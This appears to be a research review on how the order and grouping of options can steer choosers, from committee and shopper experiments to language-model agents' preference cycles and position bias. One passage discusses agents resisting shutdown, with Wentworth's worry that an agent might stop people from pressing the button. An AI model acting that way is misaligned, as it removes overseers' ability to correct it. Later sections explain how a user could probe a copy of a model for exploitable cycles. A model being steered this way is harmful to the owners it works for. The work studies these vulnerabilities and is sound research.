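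Grouping the best television, a colour console, with the worst, a black-and-white portable, more than doubles the portable's chance of being chosen. The chooser often picks that group because it contains the console, and then picks the portable over the console 30% of the time. With weights that Hauser chose to make the effect vivid, a similar grouping raises an option's chance from 0.1% to 12.5%.

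The two bottom-up agendas have smaller effects. Colour is the easier comparison because the chooser prefers it four times out of five, but prefers a console only three times out of five. Starting with the easier comparison helps the options that were already likely to win. Starting with the harder one helps the others, so it is the better order for a user whose favourite is unlikely to win.

An agenda can even lead to an option that the chooser would never pick from the full list. Hauser imagines two tour companies. One offers Japan on Japan Air Lines with free drinks, or Japan on Northwest. The other offers Japan on Japan Air Lines without free drinks, or Hong Kong on Northwest. Nobody who saw all four trips would choose Japan Air Lines without the drinks.

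But suppose a customer chooses the company first and considers only what each offers that the other doesn't. The first company's only advantage is the drinks, and the second's is Hong Kong. If Hong Kong matters much more than drinks, and Japan matters more than either, the customer will usually choose the second company and then go to Japan. In Hauser's example, the chance of choosing the inferior trip rises from zero to 93%.

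Hauser points out that this can be sensible. Someone who has to choose a company in January and a trip in June may give up free drinks to keep Hong Kong available. An agent gets no such benefit from the delay when a user asks it to choose a company and then, a minute later, a trip.

### Options the agent can't rank

An agent has incomplete preferences if it leaves some pairs of options unranked. This is different from a tie, which any small improvement to one of the options would break. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. This person still has no preference when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No set of scores can describe these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint.

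Philosophers use small improvements like the chocolate chips to argue that people's preferences are incomplete. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which such arguments succeed, and concludes that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

A series of choices can still go wrong. Suppose a travel assistant has reserved a hotel room with breakfast (A). The user suggests a cottage (B), which has a kitchen but is further from the centre. The assistant can't rank the two, so it has no reason to object and makes the swap. The user then suggests the same hotel room at the same price without breakfast (A-minus). The assistant can't rank this against the cottage either, and swaps again. It has now exchanged A for A-minus, which it would have refused to do directly.

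How easily this happens depends on what the assistant does when it has no preference. Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random. If the assistant is equally likely to accept or reject each suggestion, the two suggestions lead to A-minus one time in four. A user who repeats each suggestion until the assistant accepts will eventually lead it to A-minus.

The assistant could instead keep what it has unless it strictly prefers the alternative. It would then never give up A for the cottage, so the trick would fail. But the same rule can make it miss an improvement. If it starts with A-minus and the user will offer A only after it has moved to the cottage, it will refuse the cottage and never get the breakfast.

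*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) bases its argument against incomplete preferences on this second problem. The essay retracts Wentworth's earlier view that an agent could follow the cautious rule without making any avoidable sacrifice. It treats the agent as a group of subagents, each with a complete ranking and a veto over every trade.

Their example is two people sharing a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can miss a route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

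John and David can solve the problem with a contract. John agrees to let some trades from mushroom to anchovy go through, and David does the same for trades from anchovy to pepperoni. They decide at random beforehand whether each promise will apply, using probabilities that keep their overall chance of ending up with anchovy the same. The contract only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, so both do better on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has an incentive to fill them and will end up acting on a single complete ranking.

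That would prevent steering by order, since a fixed ranking guarantees path independence. But some researchers want to keep the gaps. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they won't spend effort resisting shutdown. The agent must still have no preference when either option is slightly improved, which is possible only if its preferences are incomplete.

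Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is awkward to assume John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this assumption fits cases where a designer or a training process settles an agent's preferences before it starts work. John and David also need to agree on which offers are likely, or they may not find a contract that suits both.

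### Rules that use memory or planning

Thornley replies that the short-sighted veto causes the loss, not the incomplete preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley stresses that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions about how an agent chooses, and that these assumptions may be false. An agent with a different choice rule can avoid the loss while its preferences stay incomplete.

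One such rule, which Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. The agent rejects a sequence if another available one is at least as good by every ranking it holds and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. In the hotel example, this has two consequences:

- Having given up the room with breakfast, the assistant won't accept the room without it. This takes only memory.
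- If it starts with the room without breakfast and knows that the cottage will lead to the room with breakfast, it won't stay where it is. This takes a forecast of later offers.

The forecast can be uncertain. An assistant that sees a 50% chance of a later offer can treat the cottage as a gamble and compare it with its current room. If it doesn't know that the offer might come, it will miss the breakfast, but so might a person with complete preferences who didn't know either.

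*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal version called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent lists the plans it now finds acceptable and excludes any that was strictly worse than another on the list at an earlier point. It may choose any plan that remains. The rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, because it only narrows the choice among plans that were already acceptable.

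Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never knowingly ends up with a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result covers agents that make a new plan at every step and agents that reason backwards from the end. It also holds when outcomes are uncertain, although for agents that replan, the proof requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. An agent that makes a plan at the start and sticks to it avoids both outcomes by construction.

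Critics call sticking to a plan irrational. Gustafsson holds that a choice should depend only on the options the agent still has, and the room with breakfast is no longer one of them once the assistant has given it up. Thornley answers that a designer needs to know only whether an agent can follow a plan, and it clearly can. This seems right when the aim is to build an agent that resists steering, since the designer doesn't have to show that every rational agent would behave the same way.

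A more serious worry is that these rules may gradually fill the gaps in the assistant's preferences. After the assistant has swapped the room with breakfast for the cottage, it has to keep the cottage when the user offers the room without breakfast. From then on, it acts as if it preferred the cottage to that room, although it had no such preference at the start. Each good option it passes up can add another such constraint. Petersen calls this trammelling.

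Petersen's answer depends on what the agent knows. If the agent can foresee the possible choices, it selects a complete plan at the outset and then carries it out. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will go, but its choice was still arbitrary. Petersen supports this part with a conceptual argument, not a formal proof.

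If the agent doesn't know that further choices are coming, as in most conversations with a user, some trammelling can occur. Petersen proves limits on it for cases without chance events. If later requests bring no new options, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among the options that were acceptable at the start. If they do bring new options, the agent can still choose at least one option from each group of mutually comparable options. For example, if hotel rooms form one group and cottages another, the assistant would never have to rank the best room against the best cottage.

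In the discussion below Petersen's essay, Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan it acts as though its preferences were complete. An agent whose plan involved the shutdown button staying unpressed might then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen replied that picking one acceptable plan doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the agent might pick another from the same list next time. The rest of Thornley's proposal is meant to rule out tampering with the button. Wentworth and Petersen did not settle whether an agent's behaviour would still show the gaps in the preferences that went into its rule.

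An assistant that had completed its preferences would make the same choice between the hotel room with breakfast and the cottage, whatever order the user offered them in. Under Petersen's rule, it could end up with either, so a user who wanted the cottage might get it by offering it repeatedly. The user couldn't lead the assistant from the room with breakfast to the worse room without it, as long as the assistant remembered having had the better one. If the user opened a new conversation and the assistant had no record of the first swap, it would again be unable to rank the cottage against the room without breakfast.

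## Experiments on agendas with people

Agenda theory assumes that voters follow fixed rules, but real people return favours and resent being outmanoeuvred. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested how much power setting the agenda gives someone over real committees and, later, over individual shoppers.

### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft for its members. Early discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The club would settle the question by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda, as they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978).

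Even 200 fleets would make 19,900 pairs to compare, so a meeting like this can finish only by voting on groups of fleets. The grouping can decide the result. Suppose a third of the members want touring aircraft, a third want basic trainers and a third want a mixed fleet. The touring and trainer camps both rank the mixed fleet second, and the mixed camp prefers touring aircraft to trainers. The mixed fleet then beats either alternative two to one, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

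An agenda setter who wants touring aircraft can open by asking, "Should the club specialise in one type?" If members vote for whichever group of options contains their favourite, the touring and trainer camps both vote yes. The next vote is between touring aircraft and trainers, and touring aircraft win with the mixed camp's support.

The same question backfires if members vote to avoid what they like least. Each camp, touring and trainer, then opposes specialising because the club might end up with the other camp's aircraft, and the mixed fleet wins. A setter who groups options therefore needs to know how members judge a whole group, as well as how they rank the options in it.

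In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) developed a mathematical model of how an agenda influences a group's decision. They applied their theory to a real decision and ran several series of experiments. From these they argued that the way options are grouped for adoption or elimination is a major influence on what a group chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model. Their argument depends more on the experiments, because a single meeting that nobody can rerun with a different agenda is weak evidence.

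In their later article, Plott and Levine write that controlling a group's decision through the agenda alone appears possible "within a range of circumstances". They say the limits of that range, and the exact principles behind the influence, were still unknown.

### A chair who orders the proposals

The flying club was choosing a single fleet, so each vote removed possibilities. Many committees instead decide on a series of separate proposals, any number of which can pass. Order should matter less for these committees, because no proposal rules out another.

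In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) tested this with 225 participants at the University of Konstanz. Committees of three voted on three proposals by simple majority. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two, so each proposal on its own hurt a majority. If all three passed, every member gained two points.

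A committee of selfish members would reject every proposal, whatever the order of the votes. On the last vote, the two members who stand to lose have no favours left to earn, so they vote no. Members who foresee this have no reason to trade favours in the earlier votes either.

It made a large difference to the real ones. In some sessions a computer set the order at random, and in others a chair chose it. Some committees saw how each member had voted, while others saw only the result. The table shows how often members voted for a proposal that cost them points:

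| Who set the order | Ballot | Voted on first | Voted on second | Voted on third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Secret | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Chair | Secret | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Computer | Open | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Chair | Open | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Members supported early proposals hoping that the beneficiary would return the favour. An open ballot made this easier because the beneficiary could see who had helped. Once members had what they wanted, they had less reason to support the last proposal.

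Chairs put their own proposal first 61% of the time, second 31% of the time and last 8% of the time, and they chose first place more often as the session went on. Under an open ballot, the chair's proposal received 74% of the other members' votes when it came first, 54% when it came second and 9% when it came last. Under a secret ballot, the chair's proposal did equally well in first and second place, but chairs who put theirs second earned less because they had to support someone else's proposal first.

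The other members reacted to their place in the order. When the chair's proposal came first under an open ballot, 87% of the members in second place voted for it, but only 60% of those in last place did. When the opening proposal came from someone other than the chair, 76% of members in last place voted for it. Under a secret ballot, where the chair could not identify opponents, 19% of members in last place voted for the chair's opening proposal and 48% for another member's.

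Fischbacher and Schudy interpret this as punishment, but it did the chairs little harm. When the computer set the order, members in last place supported the opening proposal 56% of the time under an open ballot and 22% under a secret one. Chairs who put themselves first therefore did about as well with these members as someone who had reached first place by luck. They missed out on the extra goodwill that members showed when a chair gave first place to someone else.

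Chairs were also more likely than other members to reciprocate. Under a secret ballot, chairs whose own proposal had passed first supported the last proposal 48% of the time, compared with 13% for other members in that position. Committees with a chair passed more proposals on average (2.16 versus 1.75 under an open ballot), but the increase was statistically significant only when chairs put their own proposal second.

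This kind of control requires members to know what the others want. Fischbacher and Schudy contrast their results with a 2011 experiment by Alessandra Casella, in which preferences were private and the ballot was secret. Chairs in that experiment used the order to signal which proposals mattered most to them, not to build coalitions. An assistant might also infer a user's priorities from the order of requests, and the order would then work partly as an unstated instruction.

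### Grouping options for one person

The way options are grouped can affect an individual shopper's choice, even though the shopper has nobody to trade votes with. In a 2003 experiment by Bown and colleagues, people chose a direction to walk in and then, if it led to more than one nightclub, which one to visit. A replication team describes the set-up in *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #595*. Club Diesel cost more than Club Cherish but was more enjoyable. Club Atom cost more than Diesel and was no more enjoyable, so nobody had a reason to prefer it to Diesel.

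The experimenters varied which of the two better clubs lay in the same direction as Atom. People were more likely to pick a club when it was grouped with Atom than when it was on its own. All three clubs were available either way, so the grouping alone caused the change. Wanting to keep options open can't justify this, because Atom could never be a better choice than Diesel.

Marketing researchers had already found a similar pattern with brands. In *Experiments in Constrained Choice*, Kahn, Moore and Glazer (1987) studied how people choose when an outside constraint limits or groups their options. Researchers used preference trees, which treat a shopper's decision as a top-down agenda, to predict such choices, but the results contradicted them. To explain this, Glazer, Kahn and Moore (1991) proposed in *The Influence of External Constraints on Brand Choice* that people are biased against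 an option that forms a group by itself. They improved the trees' predictions by correcting for this.

The bias matters because Hauser's result, that a top-down agenda has no effect when it follows the options' own divisions, assumes that people judge a branch only by its options' features. If people are less likely to choose an option simply because it is alone on its branch, even a natural-looking question can tilt the choice. For example, asking "Do you want the specialist, or one of the three general suppliers?" would make them less likely to choose the specialist.

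### Choosing from pairs before the full list

In the experiments most similar to a user's series of requests, people choose between pairs of products and then from all of them. Simonson, Nowlis and Lemon (1993), in *The Effect of Local Consideration Sets on Global Choice*, used three products that differed in price and quality. People who first chose from each of the three pairs were more likely to pick the cheapest product at the end than people who saw only the full list. The difference was 15 percentage points in the combined results for compact disc players, watches and credit cards.

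The arrangement of a shop's displays had a related effect. A cheap, low-quality brand did better when each display showed several models of one brand than when each display showed comparable models of different brands. Seven studies supported the predictions.

In one check relevant to how a user might steer an agent, the researchers showed some people all three products together and told them to compare the products in pairs before choosing. These people picked the cheapest product no more often than those who chose from the full list without this instruction. This suggests that the effect came from seeing the products separately, and that comparing them in pairs was not enough to produce it.

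Watkins (2006) could not reproduce the main result. For a master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, *The Effect of Paired Comparisons on Triple Choice Sets*, Watkins interviewed 444 shoppers on high streets in the Taranaki region. Some chose from every pair and then from the full list, and others chose only from the full list. The table shows how many finally picked the cheapest product:

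| Product | First pair shown | Pairs, then full list | Full list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | Cheapest and dearest | 51% | 51% |
| Toasters | Cheapest and dearest | 32% | 24% |
| Ballpoint pens | Cheapest and dearest | 23% | 24% |
| Watches, new group of shoppers | Mid-priced and one other | 34% | 50% |

Neither the toaster nor the pen result was statistically significant. Across the first three experiments, the cheapest product's share was 2 percentage points higher when people chose from pairs. With 386 choices in each condition, chance could easily shift that figure by 7 points in either direction. A small effect is still possible, but a 15-point effect is unlikely for these products.

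Watkins argues that the 1993 researchers failed to adjust for differences in income, age and other characteristics between the people in their two conditions. That concern is reasonable for any single experiment, but if the researchers assigned people at random, such differences should mostly cancel out over seven studies, so they don't explain the original finding well.

The thesis has its own problem, because the quality of its products did not clearly rise with their price. When Watkins asked shoppers to rank the watches by quality, 59% ranked the mid-priced Citizen first, and 26% ranked the cheapest, a Casio, first. An earlier replication by Brennan and Laafai had also failed to find the effect, but the two failures are not fully independent, since Brennan supervised the thesis.

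The last row of the table is the most relevant to steering. The two experiments used the same watches and prices, and shoppers who saw only the full list behaved almost identically in both. But among shoppers who saw pairs, the Casio's share was 34% when the pairs began with the mid-priced watch, compared with 51% when they began with the cheapest and most expensive. The order of the pairs may therefore matter more than whether people see pairs. Watkins had not predicted this result, and it comes from comparing different groups of shoppers, so it needs a new test.

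These shoppers also differ from the purchasing assistant because they saw every product again at the end and could pick one they had rejected earlier, so no agenda could eliminate their favourite. The experiments measure how choices between pairs carry over to the choice from the full list. A user who never returns to the full list has more power over the outcome than these experimenters did.

### From people to agents

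The committee results don't show how easily a user could steer an agent. An agenda setter's success with a club is no reason to expect that any one member has cyclic preferences. The Konstanz chairs gained because people repay favours, not because of a cycle, and an agent working alone has no other members to trade with. It might treat a user's earlier concessions as a reason to agree to something later, but only experiments on agents can show whether it does.

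People also have defences that an agent may lack. The Konstanz participants knew the chair had chosen the order, and they saw the whole agenda before they voted, so those in last place could withhold their support. An agent that receives one request at a time can't do this. A committee that has caught its chair manipulating the agenda will probably remember it at the next meeting, but a user can often start over with an agent in a new conversation.

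The shopping experiments are a better guide because they involve one chooser at a time, but they rely on comparing groups. Watkins could report that 34% of one group and 50% of another chose the Casio, but not whether any particular shopper would have chosen differently under the other procedure. Asking the same shopper twice would not show this either, since the first answer could influence the second. A tester can run both procedures on the same language model many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and measure how often the choices differ.

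## Whether models' pairwise choices form cycles

A user can lead an agent around a preference cycle only if the agent's preferences contain one. To check for one, a tester can ask the agent to choose between every pair of options, each in a fresh conversation, and see whether the answers fit a single ranking.

### Counting cycles

Testers usually ask about each pair several times in both orders, so that position bias cancels out. They treat the option the model picks more often as the winner of the pair, then count circular triads, which are preference cycles of three options.

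Kendall and Babington Smith worked out in 1940 how to count circular triads from the number of pairs each option wins. If a triple isn't circular, one of its members beats both of the others. An option with s wins does this in s(s − 1) ÷ 2 triples. With n options, the number of circular triads is therefore

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6 − (sum of s(s − 1) ÷ 2 over all the options)

In the supplier example, A and B win two pairs each, and C and D win one each. Two of the four triples aren't circular, because A beats both other options in one and B does in the other, so T is 2. The circular triads are {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}. Two is the maximum for four options, so the purchasing assistant is as inconsistent as it can be.

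An agent that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. The rates below can be compared with that figure. Some researchers instead report Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when no triples form cycles and 0 when as many as possible do. For a long list, subtracting the coefficient from 1 and dividing the result by four gives the approximate share of triples that form cycles.

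### Telling a cycle from noise

A model with a single stable ranking can still produce cycles if its answers vary. If it picks the higher-ranked of two similar options only 55% of the time, asking once about each pair will often produce a cycle by chance. Testers therefore estimate how often the model picks each option in a pair and check whether one ranking could explain those frequencies.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies this idea to seven moral principles, using the probability that a model judges breaking one principle to be worse than breaking another. The looser of its two standards requires a model's choices to match some fixed ranking at least half the time on every pair. A model fails this standard only if its majority choices contain a cycle.

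A stricter rule is strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The choice between X and Z should be the easiest because they are furthest apart in the ranking.

Suppose a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. The rule then requires it to pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it falls short by 20 percentage points. These choices still don't form a cycle, which would require the model to pick X over Z less than 50% of the time.

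### The seven-model experiment

Chawla and colleagues looked for shortfalls of this kind in seven open-weight (downloadable) models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models compared pairs drawn from 50 items. They chose the funnier joke, the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment on how self-driving cars should behave. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

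The researchers built a simulated chooser for each model and task to estimate how large a shortfall noise alone would produce. Each item's score was its average win rate against the other 49. They fitted a curve that converted the gap between two scores into a probability of winning. The curve could take any shape as long as a bigger gap never lowered the probability. They then generated 1,000 sets of answers from the simulated chooser, with as many answers per pair as the real model had given. In nearly every case, the real model's average shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones.

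Mixing different prompts together could have caused the excess shortfall, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for each combination of wording and order. The four wordings came from two phrasings of the question, each with and without a role such as "professional comedian". The excess shortfall remained, but its size varied widely. The median was a negligible 0.02 percentage points when Qwen 3.6 35B compared city populations and 9 points when OLMo 3 7B did the Moral Machine task.

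OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced a cycle in the Moral Machine task. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Someone who asked the model to choose between two of these people, and then between its choice and the third person, would usually get the third person chosen for sacrifice.

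That example matters more for steering than the average shortfalls do, because a model can break strong stochastic transitivity without having any cycles. Suppose its scores for X, Y and Z average 2, 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise that is much larger for X (a standard deviation of 3) than for Y and Z (0.5 each). The model will pick X over Y 63% of the time, Y over Z 92% of the time, and X over Z 74% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 92%, so it is 18 points too low, yet the ranking X, Y, Z predicts the majority choice for every pair. The test by Chawla and colleagues rules out a single ranking with the same noise for every item, but not one whose noise differs between items.

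### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent on its own. They point out that its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that the people whose feedback later shapes the model may also disagree. In their statistical model, one of the rankings is drawn at random for each question, with fixed odds, and the answer follows that ranking with some noise.

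This makes a single model resemble a committee in which each ranking is a voter whose share of the votes equals its chance of being drawn. Ignoring noise, the model picks X over Y more than half the time exactly when X would win a majority of those votes, so the theorems about committees apply to the model's most likely answer to each question.

The purchasing assistant shows how much power this would give a user. Suppose it no longer counts criteria, and instead answers each question using price, speed or quality, chosen at random. If it sees all four suppliers at once, it picks A, B or C with equal probability and never picks D, which isn't best on anything. Now suppose the user asks about A and B, then adds C, then D. After two questions, the survivor is C with probability 5/9, and A or B with probability 2/9 each. D beats C two thirds of the time, B one third of the time, and A never.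 Its overall chance is therefore

(5/9 × 2/3) + (2/9 × 1/3) = 4/9

or about 44%. A user who could start again in a new conversation would need a little over two attempts on average to get D.

The calculation assumes that the assistant draws a new criterion for every question. If it drew one at the start of the conversation and kept it, all its answers would follow one ranking, and D could never win. Chawla and colleagues asked each question separately, so their data don't show which happens in a longer conversation.

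They also estimated how many rankings each model needs. Their measure takes account of how often the model uses each ranking, so two equally likely rankings count as 2, while a second ranking that it almost never uses adds very little:

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
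| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In nine of the 28 combinations, one ranking is enough or very nearly enough. The highest figures are the least certain, because the method allowed at most five rankings and became less accurate at five in tests on simulated data. Several fitted rankings predicted answers about held-out pairs clearly better than one did on the Moral Machine and half-lives, but made little or no difference on jokes and city populations.

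A mixture of rankings can't explain all the inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the Moral Machine, yet its excess shortfall there was about 3 percentage points. Uneven noise might account for some of this excess. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a mixture of rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

On factual questions, the extra rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 41st of 50 in its main ranking but third in two others that together accounted for 41% of its answers. Triples that included Denver broke strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples. A purchasing agent with patchy knowledge of one supplier could be inconsistent about that supplier but reliable about the rest.

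### Evidence that models are mostly consistent

Larger models' choices appear to form few cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and checked random triples of outcomes for cycles. The share of triples that formed cycles fell sharply as models became larger, to below 1% for the largest.

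Mazeika and colleagues explain the remaining inconsistency as noise around a single set of scores, an assumption that Chawla and colleagues reject. Their results conflict less than this disagreement suggests, because Mazeika and colleagues let the amount of noise vary between outcomes, which allows the kind of shortfall that Chawla and colleagues found. The measurements also differed, since Mazeika and colleagues counted loops and Chawla and colleagues measured shortfalls, which can occur without a loop.

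The low rate may not hold for a shortlist of similar suppliers, because loops are more likely between options of similar value. Most outcomes in a varied list of 500 are easy to tell apart. Even a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 loops among the 20.7 million possible triples of 500 outcomes.

An earlier experiment with the card game Dominion also linked capability to consistency. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which of two cards they would rather have, drawing the cards from random sets of six. GPT-4's choices formed far fewer cycles. When the researchers showed GPT-4 one of its cycles and asked whether it wanted to remove the cycle, it said yes every time, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept its cycles.

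Models are especially consistent in financial choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster looked at triples where the first two answers implied a ranking, such as A over B and B over C. They then checked whether the third answer agreed with that ranking, which would happen half the time if the models chose at random.

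Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, agreed every time. Seven others agreed between 95.7% and 99.4% of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku agreed least often, at 85.7%, although the discussion of the results gives 95.7% as the lowest figure.

The task probably made cycles less likely. Each portfolio had only two numbers, and a simple formula that rewards return and penalises risk explained most of the variation in the open-weight models' answers. Buchanan and Foster also averaged the results from both orders of each pair before testing for cycles. This is the right way to test whether the preferences themselves are cyclic, but it removes position bias that a user could still exploit.

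### Models as judges

Loops are more common when models judge the quality of written answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers that three other models had given to the same instruction. They asked in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which each judge's preferences were not transitive:

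| How the three models compared overall | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, the other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, the third clearly worst | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

As a judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than a coin flip. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of two answers reversed at least one of its preferences. Order affected GPT-4-Turbo less, but its preferences still formed cycles on some instructions where swapping the answers never changed them. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may apply different criteria to different pairs when the answers are similar in quality. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but made cycles more common.

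The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. None of the 1,140 possible triples of the 20 models formed a cycle. The averages still violated strong stochastic transitivity slightly. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's and beat Claude 3 Opus's 72% of the time, so GPT-4o's should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's at least 72% of the time, but they did so only 68% of the time. A company that checked its agent's average preferences over hundreds of purchases might therefore find no cycle, even though a user could exploit one in a single purchase.

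Newer judges can be less consistent than older ones. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests judges on long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for the more recent Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude triples whose results could not reveal a loop, so they are higher than rates over all triples would be.

Similar inconsistencies arise when models rank people. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked three small models which of two homeless households was more vulnerable and which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. The coefficients of consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of triples were circular. Noise or position bias may explain some of these cycles, because each comparison showed the two cases in a random order and the researchers did not average over both orders.

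Qwen 2.5 7B's pairwise choices formed the most cycles on three of the four datasets, yet its final rankings were the most stable between runs on all four. An auditor who checked only whether a model gave the same ranking twice would miss these cycles.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as the list grew. They made the shorter lists by randomly dropping cases from the full one, which leaves the expected share unchanged whatever causes the circular triples. The constant share is therefore not evidence against a simple model with one score per case, although they interpret it that way because the share should shrink under such a model. The result does support their advice to estimate an AI model's consistency from a small random sample before relying on its rankings.

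### How easily a user could find a cycle

A user with a fixed shortlist will seldom find a cycle in a capable model's choices. A list of four suppliers contains four triples, so the chance of any cycle on the list is at most 4% if 1% of triples are circular, and at most 20% if 5% are. Some of those cycles would be useless because all three suppliers in them would lose to the fourth.

A user who can choose what goes on the list has much better prospects. Ten options make 120 triples, so if 5% of them form cycles, there would be six cycles on average. To find them, the user would have to ask about 45 pairs, which takes 90 questions if the user tries both orders.

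Repeating each question adds to the total. If the model picks the same option nine times out of ten, a handful of answers is usually enough to identify its preference, but it takes about 100 answers to tell a 60–40 preference from a coin flip. At 100 answers per pair, comparing even four suppliers would take 600 questions. A script could easily ask that many, though a person typing into a chat window would probably give up. The user would also need to ask somewhere the agent's owner would not notice, such as a separate copy of the same model.

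A user checking for cycles could ask fewer questions by testing the choices where cycles are most likely. These are choices among options of similar quality, moral or aesthetic judgements, and choices where the model knows some options poorly. Cycles are least likely when every option is described by the same few numerical measures. Choosing a supplier on price and delivery time is close to the portfolio task, so an agent would probably be consistent. Choosing between job candidates or advertising slogans is closer to judging written answers, where even GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles in up to 8.5% of cases.

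These estimates come from isolated questions with two options each, and stronger models have appeared since. None of these researchers then led a model around a cycle they had found, so it is unclear how often a cycle would persist in a real conversation, where the agent can see its earlier answers.

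## How list position and arrival order change agents' choices

A user who finds no preference cycle to exploit may still be able to sway an agent's choice between two similar options by deciding which to mention first. Researchers measure this position bias by keeping the options fixed and changing only where they appear or when they arrive. The order in their experiments usually represents something a shop or seller controls, and a user can control only part of it.

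### Two products in two tabs

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports the broadest comparison of models, with more than 80,000 trials across 17 models. The trials used ABxLab, the page-altering tool that the paper introduced. In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put one of the products in its cart. In the main trials, the agent had no information about the shopper's tastes.

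The researchers used pairs of similar products from a shop's catalogue, pairs with identical customer ratings, and those same pairs with identical prices as well. The table shows, for seven of the models, how many percentage points a product gained or lost when the agent viewed it first instead of second:

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
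| GPT-5 Mini | +6.1 | −16.2 | −27.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.3 | −18.6 | −43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |

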